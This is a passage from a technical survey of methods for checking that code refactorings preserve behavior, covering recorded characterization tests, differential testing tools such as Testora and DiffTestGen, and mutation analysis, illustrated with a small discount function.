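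Inputs can also come from real use. Feathers suggested intercepting calls inside a running application, logging the results, and comparing them with a new log after the refactoring. Production inputs are realistic and can include complicated objects that would be hard to generate. However, they may contain customers' private data, and replaying them may require restoring the database to its earlier state. A week's log can also miss a case that occurs once a year. Most people who build training tasks from open-source repositories have no production traffic to record.

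### Inputs and answers from language models

Language models can write tests for almost any code, but they often guess the expected answer. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) asked eight models to write tests for short Java and Python programs. For each model, they kept only the programs on which all of its tests passed. In 61 percent of the cases they discarded, the tests ran but failed because the model had misunderstood what the program did.

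They then edited the remaining programs and asked a fresh copy of the model to write tests for each edited version, without showing it the original. Some edits preserved behavior, such as renaming a variable or adding an empty `else` block. Others changed it, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. On average, 78.9 percent of the new tests passed after a behavior-preserving edit and 66.5 percent after a behavior-changing one.

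Of the 23,977 tests that failed after behavior-changing edits, 23,737 ran the edited code and passed on the original program, which the model had not been shown. For example, one program counted the distinct strings in a list, and the edit made it skip the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten strings that expected the answer 10, but the edited program printed 9. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models relied on patterns from their training data instead of working out what the code they were given did.

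The drop after behavior-preserving edits is harder to interpret. The starting pass rate was 100 percent only because the researchers had discarded every program with a failing test. The study does not report a second attempt on the same unedited programs, which would probably have produced some failures too. Part of the fall to 78.9 percent may therefore come from this selection rather than the edits.

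Tests of a refactoring should use inputs chosen by the model and expected outputs recorded from the original program. A model's guess at the outputs may reflect how such programs usually behave, so a test built on it could reject a refactoring that correctly kept an unusual rule. If the outputs are recorded from a faulty refactoring instead, the fault becomes part of the expected output.

### Recorded tests in a refactoring agent

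*RefAgent* (Oueslati, Lamothe and Khomh, 2025) describes a refactoring system for Java that uses recorded tests. One agent plans the changes to a class, a second rewrites the class, a third compiles it and a fourth tests it. Before the refactoring, the testing agent runs EvoSuite on the class and adds the resulting tests to the developers' own. When a test fails, the testing agent sends the test and a summary of the failure to the rewriting agent. If the class still fails after 20 rounds, the system abandons that refactoring.

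With GPT-4o, the system reached a median test pass rate of 90 percent across eight open-source projects, compared with 44.5 percent for a single agent making one attempt with the same context. This difference does not isolate the effect of the recorded tests, because the single agent had no chance to repair its mistakes. Oueslati and colleagues also measured the effect of removing information about related code and of allowing more rounds of repair, but they did not remove the EvoSuite tests.

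The 90 percent figure is also weak evidence of preserved behavior in general, because the agent used failures from the same tests to repair its code. The researchers inspected a sample of the EvoSuite tests by hand and judged 91 percent to be correct and passing, and 1.2 percent incorrect but passing. This suggests that the tests were mostly sound, but it does not measure how many behavior changes they would catch.

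### Recording the discount function

A script could record three calls to the original `discount` function, the last with a stored value of 0:

```python
cases = [
    ("SPRING", {"SPRING": 10}, 5),
    ("TYPO",   {"SPRING": 10}, 5),
    ("LAUNCH", {"LAUNCH": 0},  5),
]
recorded = [discount(*case) for case in cases]  # [10, 5, 0]
```

The version that uses `or` returns 10, 5 and 5 for the same calls, so the third comparison fails. Without the third case, the faulty refactoring would pass.

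A generator that aims only for coverage may never try a zero, because the first two calls already run every line of the original. A random generator may find it, depending on the range of values it uses. If each stored value has probability p of being zero, the chance of recording at least one zero in n calls is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Codurance's script draws whole numbers from −50 to 50, so each number has a 1 in 101 chance of being drawn. If a script drew stored values from that range, 2,000 calls would almost certainly include a zero. With a range of 0 to 9,999, the chance of including a zero falls to about 18 percent.

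### Objections to recorded tests

One objection to characterization tests is that they turn bugs into requirements. Feathers's essay includes a function that removes HTML-like tags from text. It skips a fixed number of characters after the slash in a closing tag, so it turns `a <b>bold</b> word` into `a boldword`. A characterization test would expect the output without the space and fail if an agent restored it.

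Feathers replies that programmers need to know when they are changing existing behavior, whether or not they think that behavior is right. This is a strong reply when the agent's only task is to refactor. Another part of the system may already compensate for the missing space, and a separate bug fix is easier to review than one hidden in a large reorganization. The reply is less convincing when the task also includes improvements, because somebody then has to decide which recordings should still apply.

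Like existing tests, recorded tests can break when a correct refactoring renames the function they call. *PR-Aware Automated Unit Test Generation* (2026) reports that EvoSuite generates tests for one class at a time. Those tests call the class's methods by name, so they are especially prone to this problem. Recording at an outer interface, such as the command that prints a customer's receipt, avoids it if the refactoring doesn't change that interface. But a test at an outer interface needs more setup and may not reach the changed code with the values that would reveal a change in behavior.

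Generated inputs may also be unrealistic. A generator might store empty text as a discount. The original would return the empty text and the refactored version would return the default, so the check would reject the refactoring even if the shop only stores positive numbers. The usual solution is to restrict the inputs, as Dristi and Dwyer did. Cordeiro saw no false alarms from the generated tests, but the experiment used deliberately faulty refactorings, so the tests had little opportunity to reject a correct one. In the survey by Fujita and colleagues, 13 of 60 developers named false alarms as a problem with snapshots, and 17 said large sets of results were hard to review.

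The last objection is that any fixed set of recordings covers only a sample of the possible inputs. Even the 130,118 recorded checks in SWE Refactor Bench can miss an input on which the original and refactored code behave differently. Recordings made before the refactoring are also likely to miss problems that exist only in the new code. Suppose an agent adds a cache to `discount`, so that a second lookup of the same discount code returns the old value after the shop has changed the table. The original has no cache, so whoever chose the inputs had little reason to look up a discount code, change its value and look it up again. If the original program is still available after the refactoring, a script can generate new inputs based on the new code and run both versions on them.

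## Differential testing: running the old and new code side by side

In differential testing, a script runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. The script can run after the agent has finished and use inputs suited to the patch, such as repeated lookups for the version of `discount` with a cache.

The argument for differential testing is that each refactoring can go wrong in its own way, and nobody knows how until the patch exists. Tests prepared in advance have to cover the whole program, while a differential test can use all its inputs to test the few functions the agent edited. Like a characterization test, it uses the original code's outputs as the expected results.

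### From compilers to refactorings

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes several years of testing C compilers at the computer company DIGITAL. Working out by hand what a randomly generated C program should print was impractical, so McKeeman's team gave the same program to several compilers and examined the cases where the results differed.

The team spent most of its effort on generating inputs. Random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, so the team built generators at seven levels of quality. The middle levels produced grammatically correct programs, and the highest produced programs that obeyed the rules of the language and printed enough of their variables to make differences visible. Even fairly good generators wasted many tests on programs that stopped early, usually because they divided by zero.

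Two compilers can also disagree when both are correct, because the C standard leaves some results open. After finding a difference, the team generated the program again with checks around its arithmetic, and discarded the test if they showed that the program broke a rule of the language. A script then deleted or simplified one piece of the program at a time, keeping each change that preserved the difference. This typically reduced a program of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, and often took 10,000 or more compilations.

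McKeeman also suggested a use close to refactoring. A company that replaces an old compiler must avoid upsetting customers who rely on it, so it can flag every new result that differs from the old one, whether or not the new result is correct. Google's engineers also run the same input through two versions of a system, as Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*.

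Soares, Gheyi and Serey, in *Making Program Refactoring Safer*, applied differential testing to Java refactorings with a tool called SafeRefactor. The programmer selects a refactoring in the Eclipse editor, and SafeRefactor produces the refactored program. It then finds the methods common to both versions, generates tests for them, and runs the same tests on each version. If a test passes on one version and fails on the other, SafeRefactor reports a change in behavior.

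*Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines*, by Soares, Gheyi and Massoni, gives an example. Class B inherits from class A, and each has its own method `k`, which returns 1 in A and 2 in B. Another method in B explicitly calls A's `k`. When Eclipse moved that method into A, it changed the call to run B's `k`, so a public method that used to return 1 now returned 2. SafeRefactor generated 78 tests within its default two-second limit, and 64 of them passed on the original program and failed on the refactored one.

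Soares and colleagues also ran SafeRefactor on refactorings that developers had tested and believed to be correct, in seven real Java applications of 3,000 to 100,000 lines. It found a change in behavior in one, the drawing program JHotDraw, and compilation errors in two others. It detected all but one of the behavior changes in a catalog of refactorings already known to be faulty.

The largest experiment tested the refactoring tools themselves. Soares and colleagues generated small Java programs, had Eclipse, NetBeans and a research tool refactor them, and checked 153,444 results with SafeRefactor. They traced the failures to 63 bugs that changed behavior and 57 that caused compilation errors. But the generated methods had at most one parameter and a single return statement, so two seconds of random testing could explore them much more thoroughly than ordinary code.

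SafeRefactor directly tests only methods whose full signature, including name and parameter types, is the same in both versions. It can test a renamed method only through a method whose signature hasn't changed. It also cannot show that the agent did what the task required. Choi, Fujiwara and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Refactoring Detection Techniques Based on Change History Analysis*, point out that comparing behavior does not identify which refactoring took place. A differential test therefore needs a separate check of the code's structure.

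### How a comparison works

The script first needs inputs that are valid for the original code. A binary search, for example, works only on a sorted list, and random lists are rarely sorted. In *DIFUZZI*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had a language model write the input generator. For binary search, the generator produced a sorted list of distinct numbers and a number to search for, which was sometimes taken from the list and sometimes unrelated to it. Their tool runs each generator on 100 random byte strings and checks that the original program finishes normally on the resulting inputs. If a generator fails this check, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to three attempts in total. In a trial on 500 pairs of short programs, only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made the original program fail.

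This filter can hide refactoring mistakes in error handling. Some programs raise errors on purpose, for example to reject a negative price, and other code may depend on those errors. If the generator avoids every input on which the original fails, the comparison never tests whether the refactored version still rejects negative prices. Existing tests often miss error handling too, so they may not catch the mistake either.

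The inputs must also reach the changed lines. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps inputs that run new parts of the code and makes small random changes to them to produce more. DIFUZZI uses coverage from both versions, which helps when a refactoring has removed a branch. Another approach is to show a language model the patch and have it write the tests. Testora, the tool presented in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025), does this by requesting up to 40 short test scripts for each pull request, half for normal use and half for unusual cases. Depending on the project, 52 to 81 percent of the scripts ran at least one changed line.

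Both versions need a common interface, and keeping one can restrict the refactoring. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fuzzing for Porting Programs* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model translated Zopfli, a compression program, from C to Rust. The Rust version gave identical results on every input the experimenter tried. However, the experimenter had kept the two versions' interfaces the same at each step to allow comparison, which made the new code look unlike normal Rust in many places. Comparing only the finished programs would allow more freedom but make differences harder to trace to their causes.

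Next, the script runs the two versions in isolation. If they share a table, a file or a database, the original can change it before the refactored version reads it, which makes the comparison unfair. Testora builds the project twice, in separate containers, and runs each test in both.

Testora then compares everything the two versions print, including the trace of any error. Error traces contain line numbers, which often change in a refactoring, so Pradel discards tests on which both versions fail. This avoids many false alarms, but it also misses refactorings that replace one kind of error with another. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) compares the type of error instead. It counts a difference if only one version fails, if both fail with different types of error, or if both finish with different outputs, but not if only the error message changes.

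Before comparing outputs, DiffTestGen removes incidental details such as timestamps. It also runs each test twice on each version and discards the test if either version's two results differ. Suppose a test of a correct refactoring prints an unusual result in 10 percent of runs, on either version. The first comparison would show a false difference 18 percent of the time. DiffTestGen would report that difference only if the second pair of runs repeated the same two results, so the chance of a false report falls to 1.6 percent.

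Discarding every unstable test can hide instability that the refactoring introduced. For example, an agent might replace a sorted list with a Python set, which can print its items in a different order each time the program starts. DiffTestGen's rule would discard the test if the order changed between runs, even though the original's output is stable. For a refactoring, it would be safer to discard a test only when the original's output is unstable, and to examine cases in which only the new version's output is.

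### Testora and the question of intent

Most pull requests are supposed to change behavior, so a tool that reported every difference would mostly report intended ones. When Testora finds a difference, it prompts a language model with the pull request's description and five questions: whether the difference is noteworthy, whether randomness could explain it, whether the test used only public functions, whether the inputs were legal, and whether the developer intended the new result. Testora reports the difference only if all five answers indicate an unintended change.

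Pradel labeled 164 differences by hand, 25 of them as unintended. The model found about 15 of those 25 (60 percent recall) and raised about 11 false alarms (58 percent precision). Across four popular Python projects, Testora found 19 bugs that pull requests had introduced. Six had already been fixed by the time of the study. Pradel reported 13 to the developers, who confirmed 10.

Testora also found 11 pull requests that had fixed a bug by accident. One of these, described as a "minor refactor" of the data-conversion library marshmallow, corrected the output of a function that lists the arguments another function accepts. Users may well prefer the new output, but the change was not a pure refactoring, and a check that treats the original code's output as correct would reject it.

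When a task asks only for a refactoring, intent is much easier to judge, because the developer wanted no change in behavior. The reward script still has to check whether a difference comes from randomness or from an illegal input. Otherwise, it would penalize agents for differences that no user could encounter.

### DiffTestGen

Hu and colleagues built DiffTestGen on top of Testora to address the common problem of tests that never reach the changed code. Projects often have internal functions, and a test that calls one directly may exercise it in a way no user could. A language model given only the patch may be unable to identify which public function leads to the internal one.

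DiffTestGen finds routes from public functions to a changed private function using a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. It traces callers backward from the changed function until it reaches public functions, ignoring routes that loop. It takes the shortest route from each public function and keeps the five shortest of those. It gives the language model each public function's import instructions, parameters and documentation. In marshmallow, for example, a change to the private function `_run_validator` can be tested through the public function `validate`.

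The model then writes a set of tests. If a test contains invalid code, calls a private function or crashes, DiffTestGen sends it back to the model with the error message, making up to five attempts at each kind of repair. It discards tests that are still invalid or still call private functions, but keeps those that still crash, because a crash can be a difference between the versions.

DiffTestGen next measures how much of the change the tests ran, using a figure that Hu and colleagues call union coverage:

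(changed lines run in the old version + changed lines run in the new version) / (all changed lines in both versions)

Unlike diff coverage, union coverage includes deleted lines. The simplification of `discount` removes four lines and adds one. A test that looks up only a listed code runs three of the deleted lines and the new one, so its union coverage is 4/5, or 80 percent. It doesn't run the old line that returned the default.

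If some changed lines remain untested, DiffTestGen picks the earlier test that came closest to them. It shows the model this test and the relevant functions, with comments marking which lines the test ran and which it still needs to reach. The model writes more tests, and the process repeats until coverage reaches 100 percent or stops improving. Few pull requests needed many extra rounds. The model wrote 14,154 tests in the first round, 766 in the second and 135 in all later rounds.

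Hu and colleagues tested the method on 463 pull requests from four Python projects, and it exposed a difference in 78.2 percent of them. On the 439 requests in the larger of their two overlapping datasets, they also measured what each part contributed, using the same language model throughout:

| Method | Requests with a difference exposed | Union coverage | Tests written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testora | 251 | 77.1% | 14,129 |
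| Testora, asking for five times as many tests | 277 | 80.7% | 66,948 |
| Testora with coverage feedback | 261 | 80.7% | 14,988 |
| Testora with entry-point information | 330 | 85.8% | 14,120 |
| DiffTestGen (both additions) | 350 | 92.7% | 15,055 |

Information about entry points helped most. Adding it to Testora exposed differences in 79 more pull requests with almost the same number of tests, while running nearly five times as many tests exposed differences in only 26 more. More tests of the same sort are little help when the model cannot import the changed function correctly. In one single-line pull request for the machine learning library Keras, every test from Testora failed for this reason.

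On average, DiffTestGen took 15.9 minutes and cost $0.041 in model fees for each pull request. At that rate, checking 1,000 patches would cost about $41 and take about 265 hours, so running time may be a bigger obstacle than fees, though a company could check many patches at once.

The 78.2 percent figure does not measure how many faulty refactorings DiffTestGen would catch, because most of these pull requests were not refactorings. A deliberate change is often easy to expose. If a developer adds a new option to a function, any test that uses the option will fail on the old version. *ADAPT* (2026), which also generates tests for pull requests, counts missing functionality in the old code as a reason for a test to fail there. But a faulty refactoring may differ from the original on only a few unusual inputs.

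Neither DiffTestGen nor either version of Testora exposed a difference in 69 requests. Hu and colleagues found that these were largely changes with little or no effect on behavior, including refactorings, so finding nothing may have been correct for many of them. They did not establish how many of the 69 preserved behavior, so the study gives no miss rate for refactorings.

To see whether the extra differences were useful, the researchers took the 70 requests in which only DiffTestGen had found a difference and passed up to five tests from each to Testora's classifier. The classifier flagged seven requests as containing unintended changes. The researchers inspected these seven and found two false alarms and five real bugs, two of which developers had already fixed. They did not report inspecting the other 63 requests, and the classifier had missed 40 percent of unintended changes in Pradel's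 data, so there may have been more than five bugs.

DiffTestGen handles only pull requests that change at most three non-test source files. Many of the small refactorings in SWE-Refactor would fit this limit if they were in Python, but an average task in CodeTaste would not. A large refactoring also has more functions to reach and more code to fit into the model's prompt.

### Differential testing on real refactoring commits

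*SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about refactoring, from 183 commits in seven Java projects that each contain at least one refactoring. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each commit changed behavior and discussed the unclear ones. They concluded that 95 did and 88 did not.

In one of their examples, a method returned a new list of the words in a text. A developer shortened it to return `Arrays.asList(tokens)`, which contains the same words, so a test that only prints the list finds no difference. But the new list is a view of the program's internal array. A caller that tries to add a word now gets an error, and one that replaces a word also changes the internal array. To expose the fault, a test has to do more than print the list, such as trying to add a word to it.

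To handle renamed methods, SemaDiff has a language model write a small class that calls the changed code through public methods and compiles with both versions. The model then writes tests for this class, so the same tests can run before and after the refactoring. Tests of these classes exposed 98 percent of the behavior changes that SemaDiff found, while tests of the projects' own calling code exposed about 15 percent. In half of the cases, no existing code called the changed code, which is common in libraries.

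SemaDiff flagged 53 of the 95 commits that changed behavior and missed the other 42. It flagged none of the 88 commits that preserved behavior. A reported difference was therefore strong evidence that behavior had changed, but the lack of one was weak evidence that it had stayed the same.

Some of those 42 might not matter to a refactoring check. The researchers counted any added functionality as a change in behavior, even making a private method public, which need not affect existing callers. SemaDiff also failed to run on a few commits. But its instructions to the model were to write only passing tests if the patch looked like a pure refactoring. This may have reduced false alarms, but a model that mistakes a faulty patch for a pure refactoring won't look for the fault. There is little reason to give that instruction when the original code is available to supply the expected results.

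### How many inputs are enough

The answer depends on the way the script draws its inputs. Suppose every call to `discount` looks up a listed code, the default is not zero, and the script draws each stored value evenly from the whole numbers 0 to 99. Only a zero exposes the fault, so each input has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. With 300 inputs, the chance of finding it is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If half of the calls look up missing codes instead, the chance that an input exposes the fault falls to 1 in 200, and 300 inputs expose it only about 78 percent of the time.

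If the script instead draws from all 32-bit whole numbers, only one of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs is zero. With 2,000 inputs per function, the number Dristi and Dwyer used in their study of refactorings, the chance of finding the fault is about 1 in 2.1 million. A 95 percent chance would take nearly 13 billion inputs.

Coverage guidance does not solve this problem. The two existing tests of `discount`, one with a listed code worth 10 and one with a missing code, already cover both branches of the original's `if` and both sides of the refactored version's `or`. With a listed code worth 0, the original takes the branch for a listed code, while the refactored version uses the default. Neither test produces that combination, but a fuzzer that records coverage separately for each version finds no new coverage in it, because the tests already cover each path.

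Trying special values on purpose works better. If the script draws 10% of stored values from a list of ten suspicious ones, including 0, each input again has at least a 1 in 100 chance of exposing the fault, however wide the range of the rest. A language model that reads the patch may do better still, because it can recognize that `or` treats zero differently and test zero directly.

When the two versions agree on every input tested, we can still estimate an upper limit on how often they disagree. If they disagree on a fraction d of the inputs that the script could draw, the chance that they agree on all n independent inputs is (1 − d)ⁿ. For 2,000 inputs, this chance is 5 percent when d is about 0.0015 and lower when d is larger, so the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 0.15 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of inputs, so lowering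 it to 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 inputs.

This limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tested ones. The two versions of `discount` disagree on far fewer than 0.15 percent of 32-bit values. But if a shop has set one promotion in twenty to zero, and customers use all its codes equally often, the faulty version will give the wrong discount in 5 percent of lookups. The calculation is also valid only if the inputs are independent. A coverage-guided fuzzer makes new inputs by altering old ones, and a language model may write twenty tests around the same idea, so 2,000 agreements from either may be much weaker evidence than 2,000 from independent inputs.

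A fuzzer can run a large number of inputs and still miss differences that a smaller set reveals, as happened in a trial of DIFUZZI. Dristi and Dwyer paired each original program with a version containing one planted fault and with a separate solution to the same problem, written by a person or a language model. With a default of 1,000 inputs or 60 seconds per pair, DIFUZZI detected all of the planted faults that changed behavior. However, it missed 8 percent of the separate solutions that the benchmarks' own tests had shown to behave differently, though some of the benchmarks typically had only one or two hundred tests per problem.

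## Mutation analysis: would the tests notice a fault?

Existing tests, recorded tests and differential tests may all find no difference between the old and new code. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the tests would have exposed a faulty refactoring, which mutation analysis estimates. Because it evaluates the tests rather than the refactoring, it can show that a pass is weak evidence but not that a particular patch is wrong.

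### Planting faults and counting kills

The tests must first pass on the unmodified program. A tool then makes a copy of the program with one small deliberate fault, called a mutant. It might replace a plus sign with a minus, reverse a condition or delete a statement. The tool runs the tests on the copy. If at least one test fails, the tests have killed the mutant, and if they all pass, it has survived. The tool repeats this with a fresh copy for each fault and calculates the mutation score:

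killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no correct test can kill it. *Investigating Mutation-Guided Refactoring Using Large Language Models* (Djajadi, 2026) gives the example of a program that sets `i` to 2 and then checks whether `i >= 1`. Changing the check to `i > 1` makes no difference.

A test kills a mutant only if it runs the changed code, the change alters the program's internal state, and the altered state affects a result that the test checks. Djajadi describes a test that calls `add(0, 0)` and expects 0. If a mutant subtracts instead of adding, the test runs the faulty line but still gets 0. A test that calls `add(3, 2)` and expects 5 has the same coverage, but it kills the mutant because it gets 1.

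### The surviving mutant in the discount function

The original `discount` function is short enough to mutate by hand. The table shows four mutants and what each returns in the two existing tests, which expect 10 for the listed code and 5 for the missing one.

| Change to the original | Listed code worth 10 | Missing code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `value is None` becomes `value is not None` | 5 | `None` | Killed |
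| `return default` becomes `return None` | 10 | `None` | Killed |
| `return value` becomes `return None` | `None` | 5 | Killed |
| `value is None` becomes `not value` | 10 | 5 | Survives |

The surviving mutant behaves exactly like the faulty refactoring that uses `or`, since both return the default whenever the stored value counts as false. Because the tests pass on the mutant, they would also pass on that refactoring. Working out why they pass leads to the missing test, which uses a listed code whose value is 0.

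With all four mutants, the score is 3 out of 4, or 75 percent. A tool that could make only the first three would report 100 percent and miss the gap in the tests. This could happen with real tools. PIT, the Java tool that Djajadi used, replaces `x == null` with `x != null`, which corresponds to the first row of the table. The Python tool built for the experiments in *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes arithmetic, comparisons, logical operators, constants and signs, but does not turn `value is None` into `not value`.

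For a refactoring, it's safer to mutate the original code than the agent's version, because the aim is to find out whether the tests can detect a departure from the original's behavior. In the agent's one-line version, the obvious mutant replaces `or` with `and`. Both tests kill it, so they get a perfect score on code that is already broken.

### Filtering tasks, adding tests and weighting a pass

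People who build training tasks can use the mutation score as a filter. They mutate the code that the agent will refactor, run the tests, and reject the task if the tests catch too few mutants. SWE-Refactor's filter requires only that some test run the refactored code, so it would accept the `discount` task even if the task had only one of its two tests.

A filter like this has to count mutants on lines that no test runs. Djajadi leaves them out of the score, which is reasonable for studying how well tests check the code they run. Scored that way, the tests of Bukkit, a programming interface for Minecraft servers, get 78.8 percent, and those of the chart library JFreeChart get 60.2 percent. But no test runs the mutated line for 6,227 of Bukkit's 7,432 mutants. Counting such mutants as survivors lowers Bukkit's score to 12.8 percent and JFreeChart's to 33.5 percent, so the project that looked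 better tested is much worse protected. Even a well-designed filter leaves the agent with little practice on poorly tested code, where companies may most want help.

The builder of a weak task can write new tests aimed at the surviving mutants instead of rejecting the task. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this for the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in *SWE-ABS*. They first used a language model to add tests for code related to each task's reference solution. They then had a model write faulty versions of that solution that still passed the original tests, and wrote further tests to reject the ones that survived. This strengthened the tests for half of the tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184, or about 20 percent, of the 11,041 patches by leading agents that had passed the original tests. The best agent's success rate fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. These figures combine the effects of better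 coverage and of the tests aimed at mutants.

One task is to refactor the code that starts the PostgreSQL database client in Django, a Python web framework. The new code had to pass the password through an environment variable, whose value must be text. The original test used only a text password, so it accepted 25 patches that failed to convert other types to text. Yu and colleagues added a test with a non-text password. They judged patches against the developers' solution rather than the old code. The added test belongs in a preservation check only if the old code accepted non-text passwords.

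A higher mutation score can also justify more confidence in a refactoring that passes the tests. Suppose an agent breaks 26 percent of the programs it refactors, the rate in Dristi and Dwyer's study, and the tests catch the same share of these mistakes as of mutants. With a mutation score of 60 percent on the refactored lines, about 12 percent of the refactorings that pass would be broken, compared with about 3 percent at a score of 90 percent.

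But a small refactoring may have too few mutants for a reliable score. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, give a formula for the case in which the tests kill all M mutants. If the mutants are independent draws from a fixed collection of possible faults, the share of that collection that would survive is, with 95 percent confidence, at most:

1 − 0.05^(1/M)

This limit is 9.5 percent for 30 mutants and 45 percent for 5, so tests with a perfect score on a function as short as `discount` could still miss nearly half of such faults.

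### Do mutation scores predict the detection of real faults?

These uses assume tests that kill mutants also catch real mistakes. Just, Jalali and colleagues tested this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), using 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. They isolated each fix from other changes and built pairs of test suites that differed only by the test that exposed the fault. They then checked whether adding that test also killed more mutants.

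For 73 percent of the faults, adding a test that caught the fault also raised the mutation score. Another 10 percent would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutant, and the remaining 17 percent had no connection to mutants. In 258 of the 480 pairs of suites, the added test did not increase coverage, even though it let the suite catch a real bug. Across all the suites, including ones from test generators, mutation scores correlated more strongly with detecting real faults than coverage did.

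Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that the correlation between mutation score and fault detection could come from suite size, because a larger suite tends to kill more mutants and catch more faults. They drew many suites from a large pool of tests for nine C and Java programs, and when they compared suites of the same size, the correlation became weak. The suites with the highest mutation scores still found significantly more real faults than random suites of equal size.

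These results are compatible. Papadakis and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so most of the score reflects mutants that have little to do with any particular bug. A difference between scores of 60 and 65 percent may mean nothing, but tests that kill nearly all the mutants are likely to kill the few that behave like real faults. For a training environment, this favors a high threshold over a weight that rises steadily with the score. It also supports writing tests to kill surviving mutants more than it supports ranking repositories by score.

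The largest industrial study comes from Google, which has used mutation testing in code review since 2014. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) analyzed almost 15 million mutants from 662,584 code changes. When a developer submits a change, the system shows some of the surviving mutants next to the changed code, and the developer can add tests to kill them. Developers wrote more tests in files where they had seen mutants more often, and fewer of the later mutants in those files survived.

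Petrović and colleagues also looked back at 1,502 high-priority bugs. They generated almost 400,000 mutants on the lines that the fixes affected and ran the tests on the code before and after each fix. For 1,043 bugs, or 70 percent, the existing tests missed at least one mutant in the buggy version that the tests added with the fix then caught. A warning about that mutant could have led somebody to write the missing test before the bug did harm. However, the experiment used every mutant the system could make, while developers normally see at most one per line. The researchers found that most mutants on the same line have the same outcome, which suggests that showing only one per line loses little.

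The Google team inspected 50 of the 459 bugs that had no such mutant. For 27 of them, a stronger or additional kind of mutant might have helped. The other 23, which included subtle configuration changes and mistakes in a program's specification, had no obvious corresponding mutant. Specification mistakes should be less common in refactoring, because the original code already settles what the program should do. But several of the 27 involved the wrong variable name, which is an easy mistake to make when moving code into a new method. Earlier research that the team cites found that adding mutants for this kind of mistake can quadruple the total number of mutants.

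### Training a model to kill mutants

MIST-RL trains a language model to write tests one after another and rewards each test only for killing mutants that the earlier tests missed. A test that kills nothing new is penalized, and the penalty grows as the suite gets longer. The penalty is larger for a test that fails on the correct solution. Zhu and colleagues started from CodeRM-8B, a model that other researchers had trained to write tests. When CodeRM-8B wrote 20 tests for a problem, the first five or so accounted for over 85 percent of the score.

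On the 164 problems of HumanEval+, an extension of HumanEval, the newly trained model killed 74.0 percent of mutants, compared with 45.5 percent for CodeRM-8B. It also used 19.3 percent fewer tests than CodeRM-8B. When the researchers rewarded every kill, including repeats, the new model's score fell to 65.1 percent. When they removed the penalty for redundant tests, the score stayed high, but the average suite grew from about 6 tests to 14.

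In one problem, a function must check whether rotating a list can sort it. A mutant skips the first possible rotation. CodeRM-8B tested the list `[3, 4, 5, 1, 2]`, which a later rotation sorts, so the mutant gave the right answer. The newly trained model tested `[2, 1]`, which only the skipped rotation can sort, and killed the mutant.

The gain in catching mistakes that models actually make was much smaller. Zhu and colleagues used each model's tests to choose among ten attempts at each problem. The choice was correct on 48.8 percent of problems with the new tests and 45.7 percent with CodeRM-8B's, a difference of five problems. With 20 attempts, the difference was two problems. A gain of 28.5 percentage points in mutation score therefore led to only a few more correct choices, although no choice could be correct when every attempt was wrong.

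About a quarter of the new model's output also failed on the correct solution, which is another reason to record expected answers from the original code.

### Letting an agent change code to kill mutants

Djajadi's thesis studies an agent that may change the program as well as the tests. In JFreeChart and Bukkit, Djajadi chose the six classes with the most surviving mutants. The agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, refactored each class to make its behavior easier to observe, then wrote tests for that behavior. The mutation score rose in all twelve runs, by an average of 6 percentage points in JFreeChart and 48 in Bukkit, where two classes started at zero because they had no direct tests.

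Some of the refactorings were useful, such as moving a calculation out of drawing code so that a test could check it. Others were unnecessary. In Bukkit, the agent added helper methods that made the classes longer, although tests of the existing public methods could often have killed the same mutants. Some new tests checked only that a drawing operation happened, not that it used the right values. Djajadi concludes that a surviving mutant should be treated first as a "decision problem", because the right response may be a stronger test, a refactoring or no change.

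The agent also found a real bug. When one Bukkit plugin stopped using a message channel, the code could delete the channel's record while another plugin was still using the channel. The agent fixed this during its refactoring, and the project later accepted the fix. Like the accidental fix in marshmallow, this was a good change that a check against the original code should reject.

### When the agent has to edit the tests

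*Mutation Testing as a Safety Net for Test Code Refactoring* (Parsai, Murgia and colleagues, 2015) proposes running the old and new tests on the same mutants to find out whether edits to the tests have weakened them. If the new tests check the same behavior as the old ones, they should kill the same mutants.

They demonstrated this on a small payroll program. One test checked the minimum pay of engineers, managers and salespeople. They split it into three and deliberately introduced a copying mistake that lowered the required pay for managers from 2,500 to 1,500. All the tests still passed, and coverage stayed at 100 percent. But the old test had killed one of two mutants and the new tests killed neither, so the mutation score fell from 50 percent to 0. In a real project, Codec, the developers' changes to the tests left the number of mutants killed in each class unchanged.

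An unchanged mutation score doesn't guarantee that the tests are equally strong. Parsai and colleagues point out that a weakened test may go unnoticed if another test still kills the same mutant. To compare the scores, the old and new tests also have to run on the same program. For Codec, the researchers built a version that combined the old program with the new tests. This is harder if the new tests call functions that exist only after the refactoring.

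### Equivalent mutants

No program can identify every equivalent mutant, because whether two programs behave the same is undecidable in general. If 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 80, the true score is 80 out of 90, or 89 percent, but a tool that can't identify the 10 reports 80 percent. A strict filter could then reject a well-tested task. Whether a mutant is equivalent also depends on the allowed inputs. If the shop stores only positive discounts, the `not value` mutant is equivalent to the original.

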